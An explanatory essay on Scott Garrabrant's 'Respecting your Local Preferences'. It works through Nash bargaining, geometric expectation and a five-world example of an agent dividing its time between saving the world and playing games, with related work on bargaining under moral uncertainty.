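# Scott Garrabrant's "Respecting your Local Preferences": how an agent can bargain among preferences that concern only one situation

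## The problem and the tools: expected utility, Nash bargaining and the geometric mean

"Respecting your Local Preferences" is an essay on decision theory that the mathematician Scott Garrabrant posted to the online forum LessWrong on 26 November 2022. Garrabrant asks how an agent with conflicting desires should spend its time. Two thirds of the agent wants to save the world, and one third wants to play video games. He treats each desire as a part of the agent that negotiates with the other parts. Each part has its own utility function and a weight, which is its share of the bargaining power. The weights sum to 1.

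Majority rule would give all the agent's time to saving the world, so the agent settles on a proportional split, with two thirds of its time for saving the world and one third for playing games. But the agent might be in any of several situations, or worlds, and it has more influence in some than in others. One proposal is that it should work in the worlds where its influence is high and play in those where it is low. Garrabrant objects that the desire to play is a local preference, meaning that it concerns only the world the agent is actually in, so extra games in another world do nothing to satisfy it. The desire to save the world is nonlocal because it extends to every world. He works out the consequences in a model with five worlds, using tools that economists and decision theorists built for combining different people's preferences.

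Filan (2021), in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, introduced Garrabrant as a researcher with a doctorate in combinatorics from UCLA who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI (2024) announced in June that he and the rest of its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. "Respecting your Local Preferences" is the sixth of eight essays in a sequence. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, uses the phrase "geometric rationality" for a cluster of techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average where standard theory would maximise an ordinary one. These include Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, a rule for deciding how much of one's wealth to stake on a gamble.

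### Expected utility and its free parameters

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty deals with lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, now known as the VNM axioms, the agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

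- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, some probability mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: for all lotteries L, M and N, and every α greater than 0 and at most 1, L is at least as good as M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N is at least as good as αM + (1 − α)N.

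The independence axiom requires that an agent's preference between two options stay the same when the same third lottery is mixed into both. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a pear must also prefer a ticket with a one in ten chance of an apple to a ticket with a one in ten chance of a pear, if both tickets give the same fixed prize otherwise. Garrabrant gives up this axiom later in the sequence.

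We can derive the agent's utility function from its choices among gambles. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The utility of any other outcome is the probability of the best outcome that would make the agent indifferent between a gamble on the best or worst outcome and having the other outcome for certain. If a concert is the best outcome, staying at home is the worst, and an evening at the cinema is exactly as good as a 70% chance of the concert and a 30% chance of staying at home, then the cinema has utility 0.7.

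Any two numbers could replace 0 and 1 as the end points, as long as the better outcome gets the larger one. In the notation of Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), if u represents a person's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a. Here a sets the scale and b sets the zero point.

This freedom is harmless for one person, because every permitted version of the function leads to the same choices. It becomes a problem when adding up several people's utilities, because the total depends on scales that their preferences leave open. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, the first post of the sequence, Garrabrant (2022) uses two characters from *Sesame Street* to show how the choice of units can determine who gets the resources. If Cookie Monster gets "a bazillion" units of utility from every cookie, anyone maximising the sum of utilities should spend almost everything on cookies.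 Under a rule that raises the lowest utility as far as possible, almost all resources would instead go to Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything and whose utility never exceeds a bazillionth.

### Harsanyi's theorem

There is nevertheless a strong argument for sums. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what is now called the Aggregation Theorem, which Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, restate as follows. Suppose that each member of a group has preferences satisfying the VNM axioms, that the group as a whole does too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then the group's utility function v is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

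v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b

The coefficients are positive if the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference.

The theorem does not fix the coefficients. Multiplying v₁ by ten and dividing a₁ by ten leaves the group's preferences unchanged. The economist Amartya Sen therefore called the result "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that the individual numbers represent choices over lotteries and need not measure anyone's welfare. In reply, Fleurbaey and Mongin assume an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and whose ranking extends to lotteries under Harsanyi's conditions. They then derive that any other observer who meets those conditions must maximise a weighted sum of the same welfare numbers.

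That dispute matters less for a single divided agent, whose parts may have no welfare of their own. But it still matters how a weighted sum ranks compromises. Under a weighted sum, the value of a mixture is the average of the values of the options mixed, so some unmixed option is always at least as good. If dividing one's time works like mixing, an agent that maximises a weighted sum will save the world all day or play games all day, and will accept a split only if the two extremes are equally good.

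### The weighted Nash solution and the geometric expectation

John Nash's 1950 paper concerns two people who can cooperate in more than one way and must agree on one. He set each person's utility to zero at the outcome where they do not cooperate, then laid down conditions for a reasonable agreement. No available alternative may be better for both. If the situation is symmetrical, the two must gain equally. Removing other options must not change the agreed outcome. If the units of utility must also make no difference, only the outcome that maximises the product of the two utilities meets these conditions.

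Nash assumed equal bargaining skill. To allow for unequal power, one raises each party's gain to the power of its weight. Write uᵢ for the utility of party i, dᵢ for its zero point and wᵢ for its weight. The weighted Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

among the outcomes that leave nobody below their zero point. The restriction is necessary because, as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a walk-through of the sequence from December 2025, points out, two losses multiplied together make a positive number.

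This product is a weighted geometric mean. Garrabrant's third post, *The Geometric Expectation*, defines the general form as the product of the possible values, each raised to the power of its probability. For a fair coin that yields 1 or 100, the ordinary expectation is 50.5 and the geometric expectation is 10. If any value with positive probability is zero, the whole product is zero. This is why a Nash bargain never leaves a party with positive weight at its zero point if everyone can gain at once. Maximising the geometric expectation is the same as maximising the expected logarithm, since the logarithm turns products into sums and preserves order.

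Garrabrant interprets the weights as probabilities. A person behind a veil of ignorance doesn't know which party they will turn out to be, so they would assign each party a probability. Nash bargaining maximises the geometric expectation of utility under those probabilities.

A simplified version of the essay's agent, with only one world, shows the difference between maximizing a weighted sum and Nash bargaining. Let p be the share of its time that goes to saving the world. The world-saving part has weight 2/3 and utility p, the game-playing part has weight 1/3 and utility 1 − p, and both zero points are 0. The weighted sum is (2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p), which rises with p, so an agent that maximizes it sets p = 1 and never plays. The Nash product is p^(2/3) × (1 − p)^(1/3). It is 0.500 at p = 1/2, peaks at 0.529 when p = 2/3, falls to 0.504 at p = 0.8 and is 0 at p = 1. The Nash solution therefore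 divides the agent's time in proportion to the weights.

Multiplying the game-playing part's utility by 3 doesn't change its preferences. But the weighted sum becomes (2/3)p + (1 − p), which falls as p rises, so the best choice switches to p = 0, all games. The Nash product is multiplied by the cube root of 3 at every p, so its maximum stays at p = 2/3. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* compares this to wages. If Alice earns dollars and Bob earns yen, the product of their incomes is in a strange unit, but finding the arrangement that maximizes it doesn't require an exchange rate.

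Moving a zero point does change the bargain. Suppose that when the agent fails to reach agreement with itself, it plays games for 40% of the day and wastes the rest. The game-playing part now measures its gains from 0.4, so the agent maximises p^(2/3) × (0.6 − p)^(1/3). The peak moves to p = 0.4. The game-playing part keeps its 40% and gets a third of the remaining time, for a total of 60% of the day. Moving the zero point only shifts the weighted sum by a constant, so its maximum stays at the same p.

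| Change to the game-playing part | Best p under the weighted sum | Best p under the Nash product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2/3 |
| Utility multiplied by 3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Zero point raised from 0 to 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Anyone who uses a geometric average has to choose a zero point, and a commenter on *The Geometric Expectation* found that this choice also matters with money. A coin flip that pays one cent or $100 has a geometric expectation of $1 if one counts only the winnings. For someone who already has $1,000 and counts total wealth, the geometric expectation is $1,048.81, so the flip is worth nearly $49.

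### Garrabrant's case for the Nash solution

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* starts from that trade of one free parameter for another. A utilitarian, who maximises average utility behind the veil, needs probabilities and scales. An egalitarian, who maximises the lowest utility, needs zero points and scales. (Garrabrant agreed in the comments that he should have said he meant preference satisfaction by "utility"; many philosophers use the word to mean welfare.) Garrabrant thinks there is some hope of finding the probabilities and the zero points, but he writes "I got nothing" about the scales. He therefore takes the probabilities and zero points as given and uses the Nash solution to set the scales. He assumes that the parties can randomise among options and that some option gives everyone positive utility at once.

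1. Start with arbitrary scales and find the action A that maximises the weighted geometric mean of the parties' expected utilities. Everyone gets a positive amount.
2. Changing a party's scale does not move A. So rescale each party's utility until everyone gets exactly 1 at A.
3. With these scales, no action has a weighted average above 1. Suppose some action B had an average of 1 + ε. Mix a small probability q of B into A. The average then rises at the rate ε as q increases from zero. For numbers close to 1, the logarithm changes at the same rate as the number itself, so the average logarithm also rises at the rate ε. But A was the action with the highest average logarithm, which is a contradiction. A therefore maximises the average.
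4. A also maximises the minimum. If an action gave someone more than 1 and nobody less than 1, its average would exceed 1, and step 3 rules that out.

In the one-world example the rescaled utilities are 1.5p and 3(1 − p). Their weighted average is p + (1 − p), which is 1 whatever the agent does, so the utilitarian is indifferent among all divisions of time. The lower of the two utilities is largest at p = 2/3, where both equal 1. The rescaling has found the one exchange rate between the parts at which the sum has no reason to go to an extreme. (With curved utility functions, the average would have a single peak at the same point.)

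Much of this is older than the post. Nash's proof rescales the utilities so that the solution sits at (1, 1) and then shows that no available point has a sum above 2. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, a paper for a 1967 colloquium, Shapley accepted an outcome as the value of a game only if some choice of scaling factors made it both equitable and efficient. In 2023, the economist Rachmilevitch credited Shapley with proving that, among solutions that don't depend on the units of utility, only Nash's meets the utilitarian and egalitarian goals together under some scaling. Garrabrant's version allows unequal weights, which the agent in the later essay needs.

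Garrabrant also claimed in the original post that the Nash solution was almost the only outcome with this double property. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld asked in the comments for a proof, since the post showed only that the Nash solution has the property. Garrabrant replied that the claim was "maybe wrong" and edited it. He gave a counterexample with three equally weighted people whose utilities a, b and c must satisfy a ≤ 1 and b² + c² ≤ 1. The Nash solution is a = 1 with b and c both about 0.71. But the outcome a = 1, b = 0.6 and c = 0.8 also has the property when the three utilities are multiplied by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. It maximizes the rescaled sum. It also maximizes the rescaled minimum, because the first person can never get more than 0.1 and the other two already have more than that. Other multipliers give the same result for any outcome with a = 1 on the curve b² + c² = 1 where b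 and c are both positive.

Uniqueness holds again if egalitarianism also requires everyone to end up with the same utility. If an outcome meets this stronger condition and maximises the average, we can rescale utilities so that everyone gets 1, which makes the average logarithm 0. For every other option, the average logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, which is at most the logarithm of 1, or 0. The outcome therefore maximises the average logarithm, which makes it the Nash solution. The difficulty does not arise with two people. Garrabrant left open whether uniqueness holds for a tiered rule, which raises the lowest utility first and then the next lowest. He also noted that even the repaired result determines only how much utility each party gets, since several courses of action might deliver the same amounts.

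## Calculating the division of time in the five-world example

Garrabrant's model has five worlds, numbered 1 to 5. In each one, the agent can press a button to play a video game for a moment or a button that has a tiny chance of saving the world. That chance is i times as high in world i as in world 1, so a given amount of effort in world i is worth i. The agent spends a share pᵢ of its time in world i on saving the world and the remaining 1 − pᵢ on playing. Garrabrant chose evenly spaced numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, and he doesn't think they are the best description of how control varies.

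The world-saving part cares about the total achieved across all five worlds:

S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

The highest possible score is 15. The post multiplies this sum by an absurdly large constant to reflect how much more is at stake in saving the world than in a game. The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of utility, so the constant doesn't change the result.

If the agent spends two thirds of its time in each world on world-saving, the world-saving score S is 10 and total play across the five worlds is 1.67. The world-saving part proposes working full time in the 60% of worlds where the agent has most control and playing full time in the other 40%. This gives p = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which raises S to 12 and total play to 2. Both figures rise because Garrabrant rounded two thirds down to 60%. With the cutoff at exactly two thirds, the agent would also work a third of the time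 in world 2. S would then be 12.67 and total play would stay at 1.67, so only the world-saving part would gain.

### One game-playing part for all five worlds

Garrabrant first treats the desire to play as a single part with weight 1/3, whose utility V is total playing time, or 5 minus the sum of the five shares. The agent then maximises S^(2/3) × V^(1/3), which is 5.50 when the agent works two thirds of the time in every world and 6.60 under the world-saving part's proposal.

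No other policy does better. Starting from the proposal, suppose the agent could move a little time in world i from play to work. Each unit moved adds i to a score of 12, and the world-saving part has weight 2/3, so the logarithm of the product rises at the rate (2/3)(i/12), or i/18. The same unit comes out of a playing time of 2, in which the game-playing part has weight 1/3, so the logarithm falls at the rate 1/6, or 3/18. Work is therefore the better use of time in worlds 4 and 5 and play is better in worlds 1 and 2. In world 3 the two rates are exactly equal when the agent works full time. (The logarithm of the product is a concave function of the shares, so a policy that no small change can improve is the best one overall.)

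Garrabrant objects that this utility function treats a local desire as if it were nonlocal. He imagines returning to a time before he knew which world he was in and letting the part of him that wants to play choose between more total play concentrated in a few futures and less play spread equally over all of them. He thinks it would choose the equal spread. On his account, when someone doesn't yet know their world, this part of them is a coalition of versions, one for each world, and the coalition won't trade away unlimited amounts of one version's play for another's.

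Under the pooled bargain, the versions in worlds 3, 4 and 5 never play. In return they get extra play in worlds 1 and 2, which they don't value. Garrabrant calls this exploitation and attributes it to merging five desires into one.

### Five game-playing parts

His second model gives each world its own game-playing part. The five share the original weight of 1/3, so each has weight 1/15, and the utility of the one in world i is 1 − pᵢ. The world-saving part stays whole, with weight 2/3. The agent now maximises the fifteenth root of

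S¹⁰ × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The pooled answer makes this product zero because three of the factors are zero. The product is largest when pᵢ = (i − 1)/i, so the agent works none of the time in world 1, half the time in world 2, and 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5.

Garrabrant's proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The geometric mean of a list of non-negative numbers is never greater than their ordinary average, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are the same.

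1. Multiply the five playing-time factors by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Multiplying by constants doesn't move the maximum.
2. The expression is now the geometric mean of 15 numbers. Ten of them are copies of S, and the other five are 10(1 − p₁), 20(1 − p₂), 30(1 − p₃), 40(1 − p₄) and 50(1 − p₅).
3. The ten copies add up to 10S. The other five add up to 150 − 10S. The total is 150 whatever the agent does, so the average is always 10 and the geometric mean can't exceed 10.
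4. It reaches 10 only if every number is 10. This requires 10i(1 − pᵢ) = 10, so the agent plays for 1/i of its time in world i. S is then 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, as required.

Total play is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28. The world-saving score is 10, the same as when the agent worked two thirds of the time in every world. So once the game-playing part is split, the world-saving part gains nothing from its proposal to concentrate on the worlds where it has most control, and the whole benefit goes to play in worlds 1 and 2.

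In world 1 the agent does nothing to save the world. Garrabrant sees no exploitation there, since the world-saving part is better served when the effort goes where it achieves more. The case for a complaint is strongest in world 5, where the agent plays for only a fifth of its time, less than the third it would get if the parts in that world bargained alone. Garrabrant explains that the world-saving desires in the other four worlds also have a stake in what happens in world 5. They reduce the playing time there but don't eliminate it.

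### Prices and a general rule

The answer is easier to understand as the outcome of a market. The parts receive 15 coins in proportion to their weights, 10 for the world-saving part and 1 for each game-playing part. All of the agent's time in world i costs i coins. The game-playing part in world i can use only time in its own world, so its coin buys 1/i of that time. The world-saving part gets one point per coin, whichever world it buys time in. It buys the remaining time, which costs i − 1 coins in world i and 10 coins in total, so the parts spend all their coins and buy all the time.

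Economists call this a Fisher market, in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed supply of goods. *Computing large market equilibria using abstractions* (2019) explains that when utilities are linear, the market's equilibrium maximises the geometric mean of the buyers' utilities, weighted by their budgets. This is the weighted Nash product, with budgets in place of bargaining weights.

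In the pooled model, a single game-playing part has 5 coins and can spend them in any world. The time in each of worlds 1, 2 and 3 then costs 2.5 coins, and the time in worlds 4 and 5 costs 3.33 and 4.17. The game-playing part buys all of worlds 1 and 2. It would be equally happy with world 3, but the world-saving part gets more for its coins there. Pooling lets the game-playing part spend its coins where time costs least, which a part with a local desire can't do.

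The post gives no formula for other numbers, but its model yields one. When the game-playing parts are local and have equal weights,

share of time spent playing in world i = (total game-playing weight) × (average control) ÷ (control in world i)

In the example, this share is (1/3) × 3 ÷ i, or 1/i. In a world where the agent has average control, the share of time it spends playing equals the game-playing weight. The less control it has in a world, the more of the time it plays there. Doubling its control in every world leaves these shares unchanged.

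The formula holds as long as no share exceeds 1, and in the example the share in world 1 is exactly 1. If the game-playing weight were 1/2, the formula would give a playing share of 150% in world 1. The agent would instead play full time there, and the part in that world would have unused bargaining power. Solving again for the other four worlds gives playing shares of 1.56/i, slightly above the formula's 1.5/i. In world 2, for instance, the agent would play 78% of the time instead of 75%.

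The model also covers an agent whose desire to save the world is local. This agent has five world-saving parts, each with weight 2/15, and the part in world i has utility ipᵢ. If the game-playing parts are local too, the Nash product splits into five separate bargains. The factor i only changes the units within each bargain, so it drops out, and the agent works two thirds of the time in every world.

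| Which desires are local | Share of time spent saving the world, worlds 1 to 5 | World-saving score | Total play | Least play in any world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 10 | 1.67 | 1/3 |
| Neither (pooled) | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the desire to play (split) | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 10 | 2.28 | 1/5 |

If the desire to save the world were the only local preference, the answer would again be two thirds everywhere. The agent's level of control affects its division of time only if the world-saving part cares about other worlds.

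If only total play mattered, the split answer would be wasteful. The agent could get the same 2.28 units of play by playing full time in worlds 1 and 2 and 28% of the time in world 3, and the world-saving score would be 11.15 instead of 10. The agent gives up those 1.15 points so that every version of the desire gets some play in its own world.

### Could a weighted sum give the same answers?

Harsanyi's theorem supports maximizing a weighted sum of utilities, and such a sum can reproduce the pooled model's bargain. If the world-saving score has a coefficient of 1 and total play has a coefficient of 3, an hour of work in world i is worth i and an hour of play is worth 3. The agent therefore works in worlds 4 and 5, plays in worlds 1 and 2, and is indifferent in world 3. Garrabrant's rescaling from *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* produces these coefficients. Any coefficient on play between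 2 and 3 breaks the tie in favor of work, which gives the pooled answer.

In the split model, however, the same rescaling gives the world-saving score a coefficient of 1 and play in world i a coefficient of i. An hour in world i is then worth i whether the agent works or plays, so the weighted sum is 15 under every policy and the agent has no reason to choose the split answer over any other. Changing the coefficients wouldn't make the agent prefer that answer. If play in world 4 counted for slightly less than 4, the agent would work full time there, and if it counted for slightly more, the agent would never work there. The same is true in worlds 2, 3 and 5.

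Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who had left OpenAI, used a similar example in a 2025 essay on intelligent agency. Alice and Bob each have a utility that is linear in the amount of cake they get, and they want to merge into one agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. Like the divided agent with only one world, the merged agent will give all the cake to one of them unless it is indifferent about who gets it, in which case the smallest incentive could decide the outcome. If Alice and Bob tossed a coin instead, the loser would have a strong incentive to back out.

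A commenter replied that an Alice with truly linear utility would happily accept no cake in half of all possible worlds in exchange for slightly more than twice as much in the rest. A merged agent that was indifferent between Alice and Bob could give the cake to whichever of them was easier to supply, and both could expect to end up with more. This describes Garrabrant's pooled game-playing part well, since that part accepts no play in three worlds for a larger total. It doesn't describe a local desire, which cake in another world does nothing to satisfy. Ngo accepted the commenter's points but answered that the arrangement fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. He then rewrote the passage to stress that a weighted average provides no way to respect Alice's and Bob's interests separately after they merge, which makes merging risky when they can't consider every possibility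 in advance.

Ngo later worked on a formal theory of how parts combine. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each part as a probability distribution over outcomes. A part's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. A linear pool averages the distributions. A logarithmic pool takes their weighted geometric mean and rescales it so that the probabilities sum to 1. They prove that, compared with the parts following their own distributions, a linear pool can never make some parts better off without making another worse off. They liken linear pooling to choosing a dictator at random. A logarithmic pool can benefit every part if there are at least three outcomes.

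For example, suppose two equally weighted parts each give 90% to the same outcome, but one gives the remaining two outcomes 9% and 1%, while the other gives them 1% and 9%. Each part's expected utility is −0.36 on its own, −0.45 in the linear pool and −0.32 in the logarithmic pool, which puts almost 94% on the outcome they both favour. But Lee and colleagues also show that for some collections of parts, no positive weights make every part better off. Their parts also gain by moving towards an outcome they all favour, whereas Garrabrant's have opposite preferences about every hour.

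Another commenter on Ngo's essay defended weighted sums by appealing to the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Two agents that merge sensibly will end up on this frontier, and every point on it maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. A weighted sum fails to single out a point only where the frontier is flat, such as when two agents divide a cake and each one's utility is linear in its share. The commenter expected realistic agents to have more complicated preferences and therefore a curved frontier, so a weighted sum would be enough.

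This holds in Garrabrant's model if playing has diminishing returns. Suppose the utility of each game-playing part is the square root of its playing time. The Nash solution is then to play for 0.6/i of the time in world i, from 60% in world 1 to 12% in world 5. Maximizing a weighted sum can now select exactly this policy. With a coefficient of 1 on the world-saving score, the coefficients on the five game-playing utilities are about 1.55, 2.19, 2.68, 3.10 and 3.46.

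But the agent has to solve the Nash bargain to get those coefficients, and they suit only the circumstances for which it calculated them. If its control then doubled in every world, the Nash solution would stay the same, but an agent that kept the old coefficients would cut its playing time to a quarter of what it was, leaving 15% in world 1 and 3% in world 5. The parts could have set coefficients that allowed for the doubling only if they had foreseen it.

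Ngo replied to the commenter that the way to reach the frontier is often to put one party in charge and trust it to take the other's utility into account, but that once it has that power, it has little reason to keep doing so. He therefore expects parties to keep some power of their own even when this is inefficient, as spouses and democratic countries do.

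## Choosing the weights, the zero points and the scope of the bargain

To apply Garrabrant's method, one has to decide which desires are local, how much weight each part gets, what each part gets without a deal, and whether one bargain covers all the worlds. Garrabrant settles these points quickly, and changing any of them can change how the agent spends its time.

### Which desires are local?

Garrabrant's evidence that his desire to play is local comes from introspection. As far as this desire goes, he cares little about play in other worlds. It also passes his test for a local preference, because before learning which world he is in, he would prefer play spread equally across worlds to a larger total spread unequally.

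The test is the weaker evidence, because a nonlocal desire could pass it too. Suppose a single part cares about all five worlds but has diminishing returns, so its utility is the sum of the square roots of its playing time in each. Playing full time in two worlds gives it a utility of 2, and playing a third of the time in all five gives 2.89, so it passes the test. But if it bargained as one part with weight 1/3, it would play 100%, 36%, 16%, 9% and 6% of the time in worlds 1 to 5. Separate parts with linear utility get more time in every world except the first.

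A local desire can also fail the test. Someone who cares only about playing in their own world, but doesn't know which world that is, might maximise their expected playing time. Full play in two of the five worlds gives them 40% on average, which is more than a guaranteed 33%. So the result of the test depends on the person's attitude to risk as well as on whether the desire is local.

Garrabrant pictures the desire to play as a coalition of versions but doesn't say how much inequality the coalition would accept. His split answer gives the version in world 1 five times as much play as the version in world 5. The agent could instead play for a third of its time in every world. The world-saving score is 10 either way, so the choice matters only to the versions of the desire to play. The split model ranks divisions by the geometric mean of playing time, so it favours the unequal division (0.38)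 over the equal one (0.33). A coalition that cared most about its worst-off member would choose the equal one. Garrabrant doesn't report which of the two his own desire would prefer.

Garrabrant accepts without argument that the desire to save the world is nonlocal. *Geometric UDT*, an essay inspired by his sequence, calls such values "nosy neighbors" and explains that they don't require other worlds to be real. For example, someone might care about the patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical simulation, even if nobody ever runs it. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before observing anything.

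The essay's main example is an AI that is unsure whether people value rainbows or puppies and gives each a 50% chance. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If these values are local, the best policy is to find out which is correct and act on it, for an average of 95. If what the AI makes in both worlds counts toward each value, always making rainbows averages 100, so an updateless AI would ignore whatever it learned about people.

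### How much weight does each part get?

Garrabrant's five game-playing parts together have a weight of 1/3. If each part instead had a weight of 1 and saving the world had a weight of 2, the desire to play would have 5/7 of the total weight. The agent would play for 100%, 100%, 80%, 60% and 48% of its time in worlds 1 to 5, and the world-saving score would fall from 10 to 4.8. Adding more worlds to the model would give the desire to play still more weight.

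Keeping the total weight fixed prevents this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply the weighted Nash solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They treat each theory as a bargainer whose weight equals the person's credence in it. They point out that replacing a theory with two identical copies that share its weight leaves the result unchanged, because raising a number to two powers and multiplying the results is the same as raising it to the sum of the powers.

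Each part's weight also has to be proportional to the probability of its world. Suppose someone splits world 5 into two equally likely worlds that differ only in the colour of the agent's curtains. If the six game-playing parts share the weight of 1/3 equally, the agent will play for 33% of its time in each of the new worlds, up from 20%, although nothing important has changed. With proportional weights, the figure stays at 20%.

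Garrabrant rejects equal weights because possible people "exist to different extents", which fits the reading of weights as probabilities. But he simply assumes that the desire to save the world has a weight of two thirds, twice that of the desire to play. Credence can't explain that ratio, since wanting to play a game isn't a theory that might be true.

### What does each part have without a deal?

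Garrabrant measures every part's gains from zero, meaning no play and no progress on saving the world. That outcome never occurs, because his agent is always pressing one button or the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the term "anti-utopia" for this kind of zero point, which gives each party the worst result available to it, even if no single option is worst for everyone.

They also consider a "random dictator" point, at which a lottery weighted by credence picks one party to decide everything. This point is undefined if a party has several equally good favourites, as a local desire always does. For example, if the game-playing part in world 3 wins, it wants to play in world 3 and doesn't care what happens elsewhere. The agent ends up playing for a fifteenth of its time in every world if a winning game-playing part leaves the other worlds to world-saving, and for a third if the winner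 chooses play everywhere.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that there is any fact about what moral theories would do if they failed to agree, since the bargaining between theories is only a metaphor. They would choose whichever zero point gives satisfactory results.

Another possibility is to give each part property rights. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) let each moral theory own a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. The theories make a deal only if they all gain. In one example, a donor has equal credence in a theory that favours creating more people and one that opposes it. If each theory spent its half of the money on its favourite charity, the two donations would cancel out. Both theories place some value on preventing malaria, so they agree to give everything to a malaria charity.

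The parts of Garrabrant's agent can't make such a compromise. Suppose each game-playing part owns a third of the time in its own world and the world-saving part owns the rest. A game-playing part will never accept less than its third, because nothing in another world can compensate it. The world-saving score therefore can't rise above its starting value of 10, and the agent plays for a third of its time in every world. Garrabrant's deal gives the parts in worlds 1 and 2 more play than this and those in worlds 4 and 5 less, while the world-saving score stays the same.

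The outcome also depends on what the world-saving part can do alone. If two thirds of the time would be wasted without a deal, the game-playing parts keep their third and bargain for more.

| What happens without a deal | Share of time spent playing, worlds 1 to 5 | World-saving score |
|---|---|---|
| No play and no world-saving | 100%, 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% | 10 |
| A third of the time goes to play and the rest is wasted | 100%, 67%, 56%, 50%, 47% | 6.67 |
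| A third goes to play and the rest to world-saving | 33% in every world | 10 |

A single game-playing part that cared about total play could start from the position in the last row and trade its time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 for all the time in worlds 1 and 2. The Nash solution would then be the same as in the pooled model, and both parts would be better off than without a deal. Property rights block trade in the split model only because the desires are local.

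*Geometric UDT* contains a similar proposal for the AI that is unsure about human values. Its zero point is whatever the AI would do if it updated on its evidence, so the bargain can't leave either value worse off than that. When both values are nonlocal, replacing puppies with rainbows helps one and harms the other, so there is no deal to make and the AI acts on what it learns. A commenter objected that in that case the AI should just make rainbows, which are easier to produce. The essay's author replied that this would be an avoidable catastrophe if people in fact valued puppies. The author also acknowledged that if two parties want exactly opposite things, they can never both gain, so the product of the gains is always zero and the rule can't identify an option that would help everyone else.

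Zero points are harder to choose when there are more than two parties. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains that two agents who fail to agree each act alone, but in a larger group some members might make a deal without the others. The essay avoids this complication by assuming that if anyone refuses, everyone acts alone.

In Garrabrant's model, some parts could gain by leaving others out of the bargain. For example, the world-saving part and the game-playing parts in worlds 1 to 3 could agree to spend all the time in worlds 4 and 5 on saving the world. If their relative weights stayed the same, the world-saving score would rise to 11.67, and play would rise to 58% in world 2 and 39% in world 3, while staying at 100% in world 1. The original answer depends on the game-playing parts in worlds 4 and 5 having a veto.

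### One bargain for all the worlds or a fresh one in each?

In Garrabrant's proposal, the agent's parts make a single bargain that covers all five worlds. They could instead make a new bargain in whichever world the agent finds itself. The game-playing parts for the other worlds would then be absent, so the one for that world would have the full weight of 1/3. The agent would play for a third of its time, instead of 20% in world 5 or 100% in world 1.

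Garrabrant describes his version as the "most updateless" one because it allows as much trade across worlds as possible. He says there could be a case for playing even more, since the parts in other worlds that care about this one aren't present to enforce their preferences, but he finds it hard to imagine a good argument for playing less. He is right about worlds 4 and 5. In worlds 1 and 2, however, bargaining afresh is a reason to play less, because the agent would no longer leave the work to worlds where it has more control.

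The single bargain gives more play on average without lowering the world-saving score. An agent therefore has a reason to agree to it before learning which world it is in, but not once it knows it is in world 5.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found the same sensitivity to scope in a case where both parties would gain from a wider bargain. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or spend it on reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

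If Jenny treats these as separate problems, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one, she can follow each theory on the choice where it has more at stake, so she lets the two die and spends the money on extinction risk. In the paper's numerical version, this outcome scores 9 under both theories on a scale from −10 to 10, while the two coin tosses score 0 on average under each.

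Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash solution. Nobody can bargain over every choice they will ever face, and any narrower scope seems arbitrary. They tentatively prefer a weighted sum of the theories' values, partly because it avoids this problem as long as each theory treats the choices as separable. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote a softer verdict from the 2024 version of the paper, that bargaining is not obviously superior but "neither is it clearly inferior".

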